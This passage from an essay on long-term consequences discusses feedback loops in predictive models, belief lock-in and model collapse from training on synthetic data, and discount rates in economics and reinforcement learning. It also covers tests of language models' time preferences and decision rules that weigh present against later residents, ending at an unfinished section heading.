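The permit system was right about the old sewer, but a system can also begin with a mistake and then produce evidence that supports it. Ahn describes a predictive model that gives fewer resources to students with few learning opportunities. Their low achievement then reinforces the model's low predictions. Ahn reports no data, but a small calculation with invented figures shows how this could happen.

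Suppose two schools, North and South, have equally able pupils and share 100 hours of tutoring a week. A school's average score is 40 points plus 0.2 points for each weekly hour of tutoring, so an equal split should give both schools 50. In the first year, flu on the day of the test leaves South at 48, and North happens to score 52. The district uses a model to predict each school's score from its past scores. It then gives more tutoring to the school with the higher prediction, moving four hours a week from South to North for each point of difference between them.

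| Year | South's tutoring hours | South's score | North's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 48.0 | 52.0 |
| 2 | 34 | 46.8 | 53.2 |
| 3 | 24 | 44.9 | 55.1 |
| 4 | 9 | 41.8 | 58.2 |
| 5 | 0 | 40.0 | 60.0 |

Every year the model correctly predicts that South will do worse. An auditor who compared its ranking with the results would find no errors, even though the pupils were equally able throughout.

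Whether the gap grows depends on how many hours the district moves for each point of difference. Moving four hours per point creates a difference of eight hours, which is worth 1.6 points at 0.2 points an hour. Each point of difference therefore becomes 1.6 points the next year, until South has no more hours to lose. If the district moved only two hours per point, each point would become 0.8 and the effect of the flu would gradually fade.

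The district could discover the mistake by splitting the hours equally for a year. Without such a trial, nobody sees how South would have done with 50 hours and healthy pupils. Ahn recommends judging a system over the whole period in which it distributes resources, as well as judging each decision, because a low error rate today can hide this kind of injustice.

Ji makes a related criticism of methods for advising people on how to reverse an unfavourable automated decision. These methods usually take the decision's target as fixed. South might learn from them that it needs to raise its scores, but they would not help it question why high scores should earn more tutoring. Ji proposes "counterfactual reparation", which means acknowledging and repairing the alternatives that a failed AI-mediated decision closed off. The proposal is philosophical and untested in practice, and it needs good records.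 A pupil who left South in year four can no longer use the missing tutoring, and the district can estimate what she lost only if it knows how many hours it took from her school.

### Feedback between AI systems and human beliefs

Beliefs can go through a similar loop. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) proposes that language models learn what people believe, repeat it to them and then learn from the people they have influenced. The paper predicts that a population will eventually settle on false beliefs that contrary evidence can hardly change. The problem is that a user's opinion gets counted twice. The model learns it and repeats it to her, and she takes the answer as independent confirmation.

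Their mathematical model has one AI system and *N* − 1 people who are all estimating the same unknown number. Each person makes her own noisy measurements and also consults the AI, which combines everyone's reported beliefs. The AI trusts each person to a degree λ₁, and each person trusts the AI to a degree λ₂, where 0.1 means treating the other's stated confidence as ten times too high. The result depends on the product

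(*N* − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂

Everyone's estimate approaches the truth if the product is at most 1, but above 1 the group becomes confident in a wrong answer. With 100 people, trust of only 0.1 in each direction is enough to reach this threshold, since 100 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1. Similarly, the gap between the schools grew when the feedback multiplied a difference by more than 1.

The result follows from the assumptions, but the assumptions may not hold for real people. People may trust a large group's opinion less than a friend's, check facts elsewhere, or use a model that learned partly from sources other than its users. Qiu and colleagues leave open how these factors interact with the loop.

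They then simulated the process in ordinary language. One hundred agents, all played by the small model GPT-4.1 Nano, started with opinions taken from a Reddit forum on topics such as whether population decline is good for future generations. In each round, an "authority" played by the same model read all their opinions and announced a summary, and the agents updated their views. On all four topics, the agents converged near one end of the range of opinion. This shows that the loop can remove disagreement among copies of one model, but it is weak evidence about people, who differ from each other far more than those copies do.

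The observational part of the study used WildChat, which contains 837,989 conversations between 167,062 people and versions of ChatGPT over about a year. The researchers measured the variety of concepts in what people wrote, especially about morality, politics and religion. On those subjects, variety fell over time among GPT-4 users but rose among GPT-3.5 Turbo users. The trend turned downward at all three version changes they could examine. For the most active 1% of users, all six measures pointed to a loss of variety after updates, but only two were statistically significant.

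The results are mixed, and the researchers call them early-stage evidence. They do not know why the drops occurred, and other changes at the same time could explain them. They observed people writing about a narrower range of concepts, but did not observe anyone becoming locked into a false belief. A randomised experiment that changed what the chatbot showed some users would be much more informative.

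### What repeated training does to a normal distribution

Developers can also create a loop by training a new model on text that earlier models wrote, even if human beliefs don't change. Model collapse is the resulting loss of quality and variety over successive rounds. The simplest example uses a normal distribution (a bell curve), whose variance measures how widely values spread around the mean.

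Draw 100 values from the curve and use them to estimate its mean and variance. Then discard the values, draw 100 new ones from the estimated curve, and repeat. The maximum-likelihood estimate of variance is the average squared distance from the sample's own mean:

*s*² = (1/*n*) Σ (*xᵢ* − *x̄*)²

The sample's mean fits the sample at least as well as the true mean does, so this estimate is slightly too low on average. Its expected value is (*n* − 1)/*n* times the true variance, or 99% with 100 values. The next round loses another 1% of what is left, so after *t* rounds the expected variance is

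(1 − 1/*n*)ᵗ × the original variance

| Rounds | Variance left with 100 values a round | Variance left with 10,000 values a round |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 99.99% |
| 10 | 90% | 99.9% |
| 100 | 37% | 99% |
| 500 | 0.7% | 95% |

Statisticians can correct the estimate by dividing by *n* − 1 instead of *n*, which keeps the expected variance constant. But *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (2024) proves that the variance still shrinks to zero with probability 1. Both can be true because a few runs with enormous variance keep the average constant while the typical run collapses. For example, if each round multiplies the variance by either 1.5 or 0.5, with equal chances, the average multiplier is 1, but a run with five of each ends at 0.75⁵, or about 24% of the original variance.

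Model collapse tends to remove rare material first. If one document in 1,000 mentions a minority tradition, a random sample of 1,000 documents has a 37% chance of missing it. If it does, a model that can only reproduce its training data will never mention the tradition, and neither will any model trained only on that model's output.

Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) brought this problem to wide attention with *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, published in *Nature*. They used "early" collapse for the loss of rare cases and "late" collapse for the stage at which a model's output has little resemblance to the original data. To test language models, they took OPT-125m, a small model from Meta, and trained it further on Wikipedia text. They then had it write a dataset of the same size, trained the next version on that, and continued for nine generations.

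When no original text was kept, perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose by 20 to 28 points from a starting value of 34. When each round included a random 10% of the original text, performance declined only slightly. Given a prompt about medieval church towers, the first model produced a flawed but relevant passage about architecture, while the ninth generation produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of various colours.

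### Whether real models would collapse

These experiments mostly replaced old training data with new, but in practice the old data is still available when developers train a new model. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) compared replacing the data with adding each round's output to all the earlier data. They trained small language models of 9 to 125 million parameters on children's stories. Error rose when they replaced the stories with model output, and stayed the same or fell when they kept the stories and added the output to them.

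A simple linear model illustrates the difference between replacing old data and accumulating it. If new data replace old data, each round adds one unit of error, so 100 rounds add 100 units. If data accumulate, round *i* adds at most 1/*i*² units, because the new data are a shrinking part of the total, and the summed error never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. A bigger dataset alone isn't enough to cap the error. If each round uses a larger but purely synthetic dataset, round *i* adds 1/*i* units and the total grows without limit, though it reaches only about 5 after 100 rounds.

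A model's error can stay bounded while its outputs lose detail. When Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained image models on photographs of faces, accumulation slowed the rise in error but did not stop it. The generated faces still varied in major features such as gender, but glasses and accessories seemed to disappear. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the original children's stories, so the experiment using them shows that keeping an original dataset helps later models stay close to it, but cannot show how much human variety they would preserve.

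Part of the disagreement about model collapse is over its definition. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think*, examined 28 papers and found eight definitions. Some require error to grow without limit, while others count any increase in error or the loss of rare cases. In one experiment, an image model's error doubled by the fifth round and then levelled off. The researchers who ran the experiment called this collapse because the error had increased, but Gerstgrasser and colleagues took the same graph as evidence against collapse because the error had stopped increasing.

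Schaeffer and colleagues argue that the most severe forecasts rely on unrealistic conditions, because developers keep old data, collect more and filter it better. In one simple model, with the amount of text now available, people could train trillions of models before noticing total collapse. They don't expect average error to rise catastrophically, but they do expect some rare data to be lost, at an unknown rate. They acknowledge that practices could change and that caution may be worthwhile. Schaeffer and one of his three co-authors, Sanmi Koyejo, also worked on the accumulation study, so the position paper is not an independent check on it.

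Xie and Hu (2026) are more worried. They write in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* that even a small share of synthetic data can cause collapse and that recovery afterwards is nearly impossible. Those claims are too general given the accumulation results, but accumulation does not always prevent collapse. *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) proves that accumulation prevents collapse under standard statistical assumptions, then constructs artificial cases that violate those assumptions and in which collapse happens arbitrarily quickly.

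In practice, developers often cannot tell human text from synthetic text. Turgeman and Tirer (2026), in *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes*, study a normal distribution repeatedly refitted to a growing, unlabeled mix of real and synthetic data. For each round, they multiply the fraction of the new batch that is real by the fraction of all data so far that the batch makes up. The estimates converge on the truth exactly when the sum of these products grows without limit. If every batch has the same size and 1% of it is real, the sum is roughly 0.01 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …), which grows without limit.

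This guarantee about infinitely many rounds is reassuring in theory, but it offers little to people who use the tenth model, because the sum takes about 10⁴³ rounds to reach 1. Turgeman and Tirer warn that convergence becomes arbitrarily slow as the synthetic share rises above half, so finding and removing synthetic data can still help a great deal.

For those people, the most relevant definition of model collapse may be the one in *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026), which compares a model's error with what it would have been after training on the same amount of natural data. By this definition, a model can improve every year and still be worse than it would have been with natural data. Average error can also fall while the model gets worse for some users. Suppose 99% of questions are common and 1% concern a rare disease. If a new model's error falls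 by 0.02 on the common questions and rises by 1 on the rare ones, its average error still falls by about 0.01, so the developer reports an improvement even though the model is worse for patients with the disease.

### Loss of variety among people

Model collapse and the loss of variety in human knowledge can happen separately. Suppose engineers keep an archive of everything people wrote before 2026, and each new model reproduces its variety perfectly. Most users might still accept the first answer they get and write less themselves. By 2056, human writing could be much less varied, even though every test of the models shows no loss. Conversely, a model may lose a dialect that thousands of people still speak at home.

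An archive is a much better remedy for model collapse than for the loss of human practice. Engineers can repair the model if somebody has kept recordings of the dialect, but the recordings would not bring back a community of speakers. An archive also would not replace a waterworks engineer who knows from experience which valves stick in winter and never wrote it down.

The two losses can also reinforce each other. A low "temperature" setting makes a model favour its most probable words. Gerstgrasser and colleagues found that error rose faster under replacement when they generated the training text at a low temperature. People who read such text also see fewer unusual ideas, and may then write fewer of them into the next model's training data. But no experiment described here has followed this whole loop. The collapse experiments compare models with a dataset, and WildChat records only what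 some people typed into a chatbot, a small part of what they know.

### What a decision system could record

Although these costs have no reliable price, an AI system can record facts that help later people notice and reverse them. For the sensor format, it could record that switching costs $1.4 million now and would cost $5.4 million in 2036. For the permit system, it could name the office that can withdraw it and list the reason for each pattern in the old decisions, including the flooding sewer. If nobody knows the reason for a pattern, the AI system should leave that entry blank, because a plausible but invented explanation would mislead later officials.

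The record should also show whether any evidence comes from outside the feedback loop. The permit office could have staff decide one application in twenty, chosen at random, without seeing the system's recommendation. This takes staff time, but those decisions would show whether the system's rejections still make sense. They would also give the next system some training data that the present one did not produce.

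For training data, it is useful to know how much human-made material has been preserved, which groups and subjects it covers, and whether it is labelled as human-made. The human-made share can mislead on its own. If developers keep one original dataset and add 99 synthetic ones of equal size, that share falls to 1%, but nothing is lost as long as engineers can find the original, which they may not be able to do without labels. *SynthSentry* (2026) notes that earlier studies of collapse described how it happens but offered no procedure for deciding whether an unlabelled collection contains synthetic data. Labelling a document is much easier when it is created or collected than thirty years later.

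The record should also list who can use the material. Shumailov and colleagues warn that companies that collected their data before AI text became common have an advantage, and suggest that developers share information about where text comes from. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that the leading companies already hold such data, so nobody needs to set more aside. Those data may protect the companies' own models, but a public library or a new company in 2056 would still need permission to use the copies, and the present owners could delete them.

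## How much a later cost counts: discounting and uncertainty

A lost tradition has no reliable price, but a repair bill does. Someone still has to decide how much the bill counts if it arrives long after the decision. Suppose the patch will leave the city with a bill of $1,000,000 in fifty years. Analysts convert a later cost *C* into its present value with a yearly discount rate *r*:

present value = *C* / (1 + *r*)ᵗ

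| Discount rate | $1,000,000 in 50 years | $1,000,000 in 200 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $608,000 | $137,000 |
| 1.4% | $499,000 | $62,000 |
| 2% | $372,000 | $19,000 |
| 5.5% | $69,000 | $22 |
| 7% | $34,000 | $1.33 |

The choice between the patch and the rebuild can easily depend on the discount rate. The patch saves each 2026 household $3,000, so without discounting, the rebuild is better if the patch costs each 2056 household more than $3,000. That threshold rises to about $5,400 at a 2% rate and about $22,800 at 7%.

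Interest is an ordinary reason to discount money. *Debating Climate Economics* (2019) gives the example of a loan at 3%, where borrowing £100 today means repaying £103 in a year, so £103 next year has a present value of £100. But this reason applies to a borrower comparing two sums in her own life. Because the city is comparing a saving for some people with a loss for others, it needs a reason to discount that applies between people.

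### The Ramsey rule

Most economists start by aiming to maximise total welfare over time. In the standard version, which Greaves sets out in *Discounting for climate change*, economists add up the welfare of everyone alive at each date, multiply each total by a weight for that date, and sum the results. Welfare depends on consumption, which includes what people buy and things like clean air, for which analysts estimate a price.

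Suppose people give up one dollar of consumption this year so that people next year can have 1 + *r* dollars more. Write *u′*(*c*₀) for the welfare an extra dollar brings this year, and *u′*(*c*₁) for the welfare it brings next year. If next year's welfare counts for less by a rate δ, the exchange breaks even when

*u′*(*c*₀) = (1 + *r*) × *u′*(*c*₁) / (1 + δ)

An extra dollar usually matters less to richer people. The standard assumption is that its value is proportional to *c*^(−η), so if consumption grows at a rate *g*, next year's dollar brings 1/(1 + *g*)^η as much welfare as this year's. Putting this into the equation gives 1 + *r* = (1 + δ)(1 + *g*)^η. For small rates this is very nearly

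*r* = δ + η*g*

This is the Ramsey rule, after Frank Ramsey, who worked out the underlying theory in *A Mathematical Theory of Saving* (1928). The first term, δ, is pure time preference, the reduction that later welfare receives only because it is later. The second term reduces the weight of a later dollar because the person who gets or loses it will be richer, not because it comes later. With η at 1, a dollar is worth half as much to someone who consumes twice as much, and with η at 2, a quarter as much.

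The second term becomes negative if later people are poorer. If consumption falls by 1% a year and η is 2, η*g* is −2%, and a later dollar counts for more than a present one. Greaves also notes that the standard model treats everybody alive at the same time as equally rich, which she calls far from innocuous. If a household in 2056 is as poor as a poor household today, the model still discounts its losses as though it had shared in thirty years of average growth.

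### Why Stern and Nordhaus disagreed

The Stern Review, a 2006 report on climate economics that Nicholas Stern led for the British government, called for deep and immediate cuts in emissions. Under most earlier models, the best policy was modest cuts at first and steeper ones later. The Yale economist William Nordhaus (2006), in *The "Stern Review" on the Economics of Climate Change*, replied that the Review's conclusion depended decisively on a near-zero rate of pure time preference. The table compares Stern's values with those Nordhaus used in his 2008 book, *A Question of Balance*.

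| | δ | η | *g* | *r* = δ + η*g* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stern Review | 0.1% | 1 | 1.3% | 1.4% |
| Nordhaus | 1.5% | 2 | 2% | 5.5% |

δ accounts for only 1.4 of the 4.1 percentage points between Stern's and Nordhaus's discount rates, although their dispute is famous for it. If Nordhaus had adopted Stern's δ and kept his other values, his rate would still have been 4.1%. Changing only Stern's growth figure also makes a noticeable difference. Crooked Timber's *Close to zero?* combines Stern's δ and η with 2% growth and gets a discount rate of 2.1%, which lowers the present value of the fifty-year bill from $499,000 to about $354,000.

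Nordhaus's main objection is that δ and η cannot both be chosen freely if the model is supposed to match the economy. Suppose capital earns 5.5% and consumption grows at 2%. Then η = 1 requires δ = 3.5%, η = 2 requires 1.5%, and η = 3 requires −0.5%. Stern chose low values for both, so his model does not reproduce the returns people get on their savings.

How much this matters depends on what the rate is for. If the city can earn 5.5%, it could invest $69,000 now and give its successors $1,000,000 in fifty years, so spending more than $69,000 to prevent the bill would be wasteful. That argument is good if the city sets up the fund and later people can buy back what they lost. If neither condition holds, the market return reflects only how present people trade with one another. *What is the general Welfare?* (2025) treats the rate in climate policy as a normative matter of equity between generations.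 Broome (2025), in *Philosophy protects the climate*, argues more broadly that welfare economics is in effect applied ethics, and that some economists' reactions to Stern showed that they believed it to be independent of ethics.

Economists have since moved part of the way toward Stern's position. In a survey of about 200 specialists that Moritz Drupp and colleagues published in 2018, the median long-term rate was 2% and the mean was about 2.3%. More than nine in ten would accept some rate between 1% and 3%. The median for δ alone was 0.5%, and the most common answer was zero.

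Official rates tend to be higher. The British Treasury's *Green Book* adopted a rate of 3.5% in 2003 that falls in steps to 1% for effects more than 300 years away. The White House budget office lowered its standard rate to 2% in 2023, but in January 2025 President Trump ordered it to restore its 2003 guidance, which uses 3% and 7%. An AI system that applies "the official rate" could value the fifty-year bill at $372,000 or $34,000, depending on which American document it used.

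### The case against pure time preference

Ramsey rejected the first term of the rule named after him. He wrote that discounting later enjoyments is "ethically indefensible and arises merely from the weakness of the imagination". Henry Sidgwick had already argued in *The Methods of Ethics* (1874) that, from a universal point of view, the time at which someone lives cannot affect the value of their happiness. A toothache in 2056 will hurt as much as one in 2026, and the person who has it will experience it as present.

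In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit compared distance in time with distance in space. People often know less about strangers far away and have weaker ties to them, but nobody proposes to discount a stranger's injury by a fixed percentage per yard. Instead, we consider the ties and the knowledge directly. He thought we should do the same with time, because a single discount rate hides the considerations meant to justify it and still applies where they are absent.

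Even low rates of pure time preference have large effects. *The Cesàro average criterion on infinite utility streams and its extensions* (2025) repeats a calculation from the Stern Review in which a rate of 1% reduces the value of people's welfare 100 periods later to about 37%. At Nordhaus's rate of 1.5%, about twenty people poisoned by the city's aquifer in 2226 would count as much as one person poisoned today.

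A zero discount rate, which counts every generation equally, causes a mathematical problem if there is no last generation. Total welfare may be infinite under two different policies, so the totals can't rank them. One remedy is to compare long-run averages, but a disaster confined to one generation doesn't change an average taken over infinitely many. Neither problem arises when a city compares costs over a finite period, such as the next 200 years.

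**Extinction.** Stern accepted one reason for a positive δ, that later people may never exist. His rate of 0.1% a year implies about a 10% chance that humanity dies out within a century. Nordhaus thinks the Stern Review justified this figure only vaguely, but extinction risk cannot justify his own 1.5%, which would imply a 77% chance of extinction within a century. The British rate includes 1% for catastrophes, a category that also covers wars and upheavals that make a project worthless. This reason for discounting depends on a probability, which causes a problem when the decision itself affects the risk. *The Paradox of Doom* (2025) argues that acknowledging extinction risk reduces the incentive to prevent it, because the benefits of prevention lie in the future and a higher risk means discounting them at a higher rate.

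Beckerman and Hepburn (2007), in *Ethics of the Discount Rate in the Stern Review*, criticise Stern for ignoring agent-relative ethics, on which people may give extra weight to those close to them. They trace the idea to David Hume and think it probably matches public attitudes across the world. A parent may spend more on her own child than on a stranger, but such ties do not weaken by a fixed percentage each year, as the weights set by a constant discount rate do. The official's great-grandchildren may matter more to her than strangers of the same age, but she has no closer tie to strangers living in 2226 than to those living in 2326. A rate of 1.5% nevertheless gives the strangers of 2226 more than four times the weight of those of 2326. On Greaves's distinction between the good and the right, a tie may permit someone to favour her family without making her family's welfare more valuable,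 and few people think it permits her to poison a stranger's well.

**Excessive sacrifice.** Nordhaus imagines a "wrinkle" in the climate that will cost the world 0.01% of output every year from 2200 onwards. He calculates that Stern's test would justify spending 15% of a year's world consumption, about $7 trillion, to remove it today, and he calls this result completely absurd.

A simplified version of the sum, with constant population and η at 1, shows where such figures come from. Growth then cancels out because it makes the damage larger and each dollar less important in the same proportion. At a pure time preference rate of 0.1% a year, all the years from 200 years ahead onwards together count as much as about 820 present years, so losing 0.01% of consumption in each of them is as bad as losing about 8% of consumption this year. At 1.5%, those years count as much as only 3.4 present years,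 and the equivalent loss this year is 0.03%.

Partha Dasgupta made a related criticism based on saving rates. In a simple economy where capital earns 4% and nothing else causes growth, the best share of income to save is (4 − δ)/(4η). With Stern's values that is 97.5%, leaving the present generation to live on a fortieth of its income. Raising δ to 1.5% lowers the share to 62.5%, while raising η to 2 instead lowers it to 49%. So the objection is at least as much an argument for a higher η, which protects the present generation because it is poorer. The Cato Institute, an American policy think tank, also doubts the case for large sacrifices because it expects later people to be significantly wealthier.

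Parfit answered that if no generation is obliged to sacrifice more than a certain amount, we should state that limit explicitly. A discount rate is a poor way to express it, because the rate also reduces the weight of later people when helping them would require almost no sacrifice. In those cases, the appeal to sacrifice gives no reason to discount.

I find the case against pure time preference stronger than the replies to it, because each reply describes a factor that an analyst can account for separately.

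 Extinction can enter as a probability, a special tie as a permission, and sacrifice as a limit on what the present has to pay.

### Discount factors in reinforcement learning

AI engineers use discounting for quite different reasons. In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions, receives numerical rewards and learns to choose actions that bring more reward. Engineers usually train it to maximise a sum in which later rewards count less:

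*R*₀ + γ*R*₁ + γ²*R*₂ + γ³*R*₃ + …

The discount factor γ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1. A value below 1 keeps the sum of rewards finite when a task has no fixed end. It also makes learning easier, because distant rewards depend on so many later events that they are a noisy measure of whether today's action was good.

A common discount factor is 0.99 per step, and its effect depends on the length of a step. If each step is a year, the discount rate is about 1% a year. If each step is a day, the rate is roughly 3,800% a year, so a cost one year away has a weight of 0.99³⁶⁵, or 2.6%, and a cost ten years away has a weight of 0.99³⁶⁵⁰, or about 10⁻¹⁶.

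Suppose the waterworks trains a system to schedule pump maintenance in daily steps. The system can save $1 today by skipping a job that would prevent a $1,000,000 failure in ten years. With a discount factor γ of 0.99 per day, the failure counts for about a hundred-millionth of a cent, so the system learns to skip the job. The engineer may have chosen 0.99 only to shorten training. Nobody decided or documented that the system should disregard residents of the 2030s.

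To match a rate of 2% a year with daily steps, γ would have to be about 0.999946, which can make training slow or unstable. It is more practical to penalize the system for the later cost when it acts. At 2%, a failure ten years away has a present value of about $820,000, so if skipping the job is certain to cause the failure, the system receives a penalty of $820,000 that day. The engineers can then keep γ at 0.99, and the city chooses the discount rate for later people separately. This method also includes costs that fall after a training run ends, which would otherwise be left out even with γ at 1.

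Developers train language models with reinforcement learning too, but each step is usually a piece of text rather than a period of time, so the discount factor does not determine how a model will weigh a cost in 2056. Researchers have to find that out by asking the model.

### How language models choose between sooner and later

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked models to choose between $1,000 now and a sum from $500 to $30,000 after a delay of 1 to 60 months. For each delay, they estimated the later sum that a model valued as much as $1,000 now. GPT-4o's choices closely fitted a hyperbolic curve, on which a reward after a delay *D* keeps 1/(1 + *kD*) of its value, where *k* is a constant. This curve falls steeply at first and then flattens, whereas an exponential curve loses the same percentage every year. People also tend to discount hyperbolically.

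Larger models' answers fitted the hyperbolic curve better, and Mazeika and colleagues conclude that these models place considerable weight on the future. The curve's shape alone does not establish this, because a very impatient chooser can also fit a hyperbolic curve, with a high *k*. The main analysis also excluded models with inconsistent answers, so the result describes only models with a stable curve.

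*Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues, June 2026) reports models' discount rate, *k*, from a questionnaire that psychologists use with people. On it, the models were several times more patient than people, with *k* between 0.0016 and 0.0041 per day, against about 0.013 for people in an earlier study. At 0.013, $100 in 180 days is worth about $30 today, and at 0.0016 it is worth about $78.

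Their follow-up test gave a very different result. They raised the later sum until the model switched to it, and the median *k* for the small open model Qwen3-4B was 0.018, slightly above the human figure. When they had the same model reason before answering, it chose $31 today over $620 in a week. At a lower offer, it had listed inflation as a reason.

They also offered 30 models a choice between $20,000 in six months and a much larger sum in ten years. When they stated no deadline, Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the larger sum 94% of the time if it was listed second and 17% of the time if it was listed first, so a figure for this model's "time preference" would mostly reflect the order of the options. When a deadline of one to five years ruled out the ten-year option, GPT-5.4 and several other leading models nearly always chose the earlier sum, while one small Qwen model did so only about half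 the time.

An official may not be able to fix this by instructing the system to think about the long term. *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues, 2025) tested such instructions on 12 models, with choices such as 20 cents in one week or in four. Only DeepSeek-reasoner and grok-3-mini responded strongly in the right direction. Both also became more patient when told to act as a finance minister. GPT-4o discounted later money more when told to be future-oriented. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) found that most models it tested, including several that reason before answering, did not reliably become more willing to wait as the reward for waiting grew.

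All of these tests delay a reward to a single recipient and involve no trade between one person's welfare and another's, so they do not measure how a model would treat later people. A woman who cannot save for her own retirement may still give up a great deal for her grandchildren, and a patient investor may be willing to leave a polluted river to strangers. Money also differs from welfare in that someone who receives it early can invest it.

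In a more relevant test, a researcher would ask a model to choose between sparing 100 people an illness in 2030 and sparing a larger number the same illness in 2080, with both outcomes equally certain and both groups equally wealthy. The researcher would raise the second number until the model switched to sparing the later group. If it switched only at 200, it would be giving the later people half the weight, a pure time preference of about 1.4% a year. Mazeika and colleagues already use a similar method to compare lives between countries, and estimate that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. Researchers could easily replace the countries with dates, although the answers might depend on the order of the options here too.

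### Uncertainty about the rate and about later people

Analysts sometimes add a percentage point to the discount rate to account for uncertainty about the future. This works only if the chance that a cost occurs falls by the same proportion every year, and often it does not. Steel drums of buried waste, for example, become more likely to leak as they rust, so a higher rate would shrink the cost of a leak just as it became more probable. It is better to multiply each cost by its probability in each year and leave the discount rate unchanged.

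The rate itself is also uncertain, and the economist Martin Weitzman showed that this uncertainty makes distant costs count for more than they would at the average rate. Suppose the right rate is either 1% or 7%, with equal chances. Present value depends on the discount factors, so the analyst should average those rather than the rates. A cost of $1,000,000 in 200 years has a present value of $137,000 at 1% and about a dollar at 7%, for an average of $68,000. At the average rate of 4%, its present value would be $392.

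| Years ahead | Average of the two factors | Single rate that gives the same result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.962 | 3.9% |
| 50 | 0.321 | 2.3% |
| 200 | 0.068 | 1.4% |

The effective rate declines because the 7% case contributes almost nothing to the average after a century or so, and the average then depends almost entirely on the 1% case. In *Gamma Discounting* (2001), Weitzman asked more than 2,000 economists for their preferred rate and used the spread of answers to recommend about 4% for the next few years, falling to 1% after 75 years and zero after 300. The stepped rates in the British *Green Book* follow the same idea.

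Christian Gollier pointed out that if analysts convert present costs into future values and average those, the high rate dominates and the effective rate rises with time. He and Weitzman later agreed that the rate should decline if uncertainty about returns is long-lasting, once the analysis accounts for how rich people will be in each case. Another problem is that some of the economists in the survey disagreed about future growth, which is a question of fact, and others about how much later people matter. A person who believes that later welfare counts equally has no reason to compromise with someone who denies it, unless she thinks he might be right. *Credible Discourse on Climate Policy* (2026) describes work that treats the weighting of generations as itself uncertain and looks for a policy that would not turn out too badly under any of the candidate weightings.

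Officials also do not know what later people will value. Suppose a city can build a reservoir with a swimming lake, which will be worth 100 to the residents of 2076 if they still want the lake and 0 if they don't, or a plainer reservoir worth 70 either way. If there is an even chance that they will want the lake, the first reservoir has an expected value of 50, so the city should build the plainer one. Officials can be much more confident that later people will want to avoid poison in their water, because almost any set of values gives them a reason to. A single discount rate would ignore this difference and reduce the value of the lake and the harm from the poison by the same percentage.

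### Whether anyone can foresee remote effects

The most radical doubt is whether anyone can foresee the remote effects of a decision. James Lenman argued in *Consequentialism and Cluelessness* (2000) that almost any act changes who is born, and that those people in turn change who is born later. A child whose parents meet during the rebuild may have a descendant who starts a war or cures a disease. Such effects could easily exceed the $3,000 and $2,500 in the official's table, and she has no idea what they are. Lenman concludes that the foreseeable consequences are a tiny part of the total and cannot show which act has the best consequences.

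The usual reply is that she has no more reason to expect the warlord from the rebuild than from the patch. If each option has the same small chance of causing an enormous harm or an enormous benefit, those chances add the same amount to both expected values, and she can choose by comparing the foreseeable bills. The actual remote effects may still differ, but the official has no reason to let them influence her choice.

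In *Cluelessness* (2016), Hilary Greaves accepts this reply for effects like the warlord, but not when there are specific reasons to expect large effects in both directions and no sensible way to weigh them. Reliable water might attract industry to the city, which could make its later residents richer but also drain the aquifer they depend on. The official cannot assume that these effects cancel, because she has a different reason to expect each and no evidence that they are equal. If her estimate of the net effect ranges from a large loss to a large gain, the choice between patch and rebuild may depend on where in that range the true effect falls.

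Discounting can hide this problem but does not solve it. At 7%, effects 200 years away almost vanish from the total and the ranking looks firm, but the official knows no more about those effects than before. Some remote effects are also less uncertain than others. Geologists can predict that a clay aquifer will stay compacted, and physicists can predict that buried waste will stay radioactive, even though nobody can predict who will be living above them. An AI system that forecasts for the city could report such effects with their probabilities and indicate where its estimates become too wide to favour either option.

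## Decision rules that include later people

Even an AI system that forecasts the effects of every option well needs a rule for choosing among them. Suppose the city has a third option, a mixed plan that replaces the control software now and most of the old pumps later. The table gives invented welfare levels for two equally large groups, the current residents and the people who will live in the city in thirty years.

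| Option | Present residents | Later residents |
|---|---|---|
| Patch | 100 | 40 |
| Mixed | 88 | 55 |
| Rebuild | 70 | 75 |

Present residents do best under the patch and later residents under the rebuild, so the figures alone don't settle the choice.

### Sums, the worst-off group and a floor

The simplest rule multiplies later welfare by a weight and adds the result to present welfare. At half weight, the patch scores 100 + 0.5 × 40 = 120, the mixed plan 115.5 and the rebuild 107.5, so the city patches. At equal weight, the scores are 140, 143 and 145, so it rebuilds. The patch scores highest when the weight is below 0.8, the mixed plan between 0.8 and 0.9, and the rebuild above 0.9.

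These figures measure welfare, so only pure time preference can reduce the weight on later people's welfare. Nordhaus's rate of 1.5% a year gives a weight of 0.64 after thirty years, which favours the patch. Stern's 0.1% gives 0.97, which favours the rebuild. The surveyed specialists' median of 0.5% gives 0.86, which favours the mixed plan.

A city could avoid choosing a weight by judging each option by its worst-off group, as the cautious chooser behind Rawls's veil did. This rule, called maximin, gives 40 for the patch, 55 for the mixed plan and 70 for the rebuild, so the city would choose the rebuild. But maximin ignores how much the better-off group loses. If the only alternative to the mixed plan gave both groups 56, the city would have to choose it, even though present residents would lose 32 points and later ones would gain only one. Maximin also protects later people only when they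 are the worse-off group, so it favours present residents if growth makes the residents of 2056 richer than those of 2026.

A third rule sets a floor for later residents' welfare. The city first removes any option that leaves them below 50, then ranks the rest with later welfare at half weight. This removes the patch, and the mixed plan beats the rebuild by 115.5 to 107.5. The floor protects later people even when the city otherwise discounts their welfare heavily.

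A one-point change in the floor can change the result. With the floor at 40 the city patches, at 41 it chooses the mixed plan, and at 56 it rebuilds. At 80 no option qualifies, so the city needs a fallback, such as taking the option that comes closest. If forecasts for later residents under the patch range from 25 to 55, the city also has to say whether the floor applies to the average forecast or to nearly every outcome.

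### Bargaining with people who are absent

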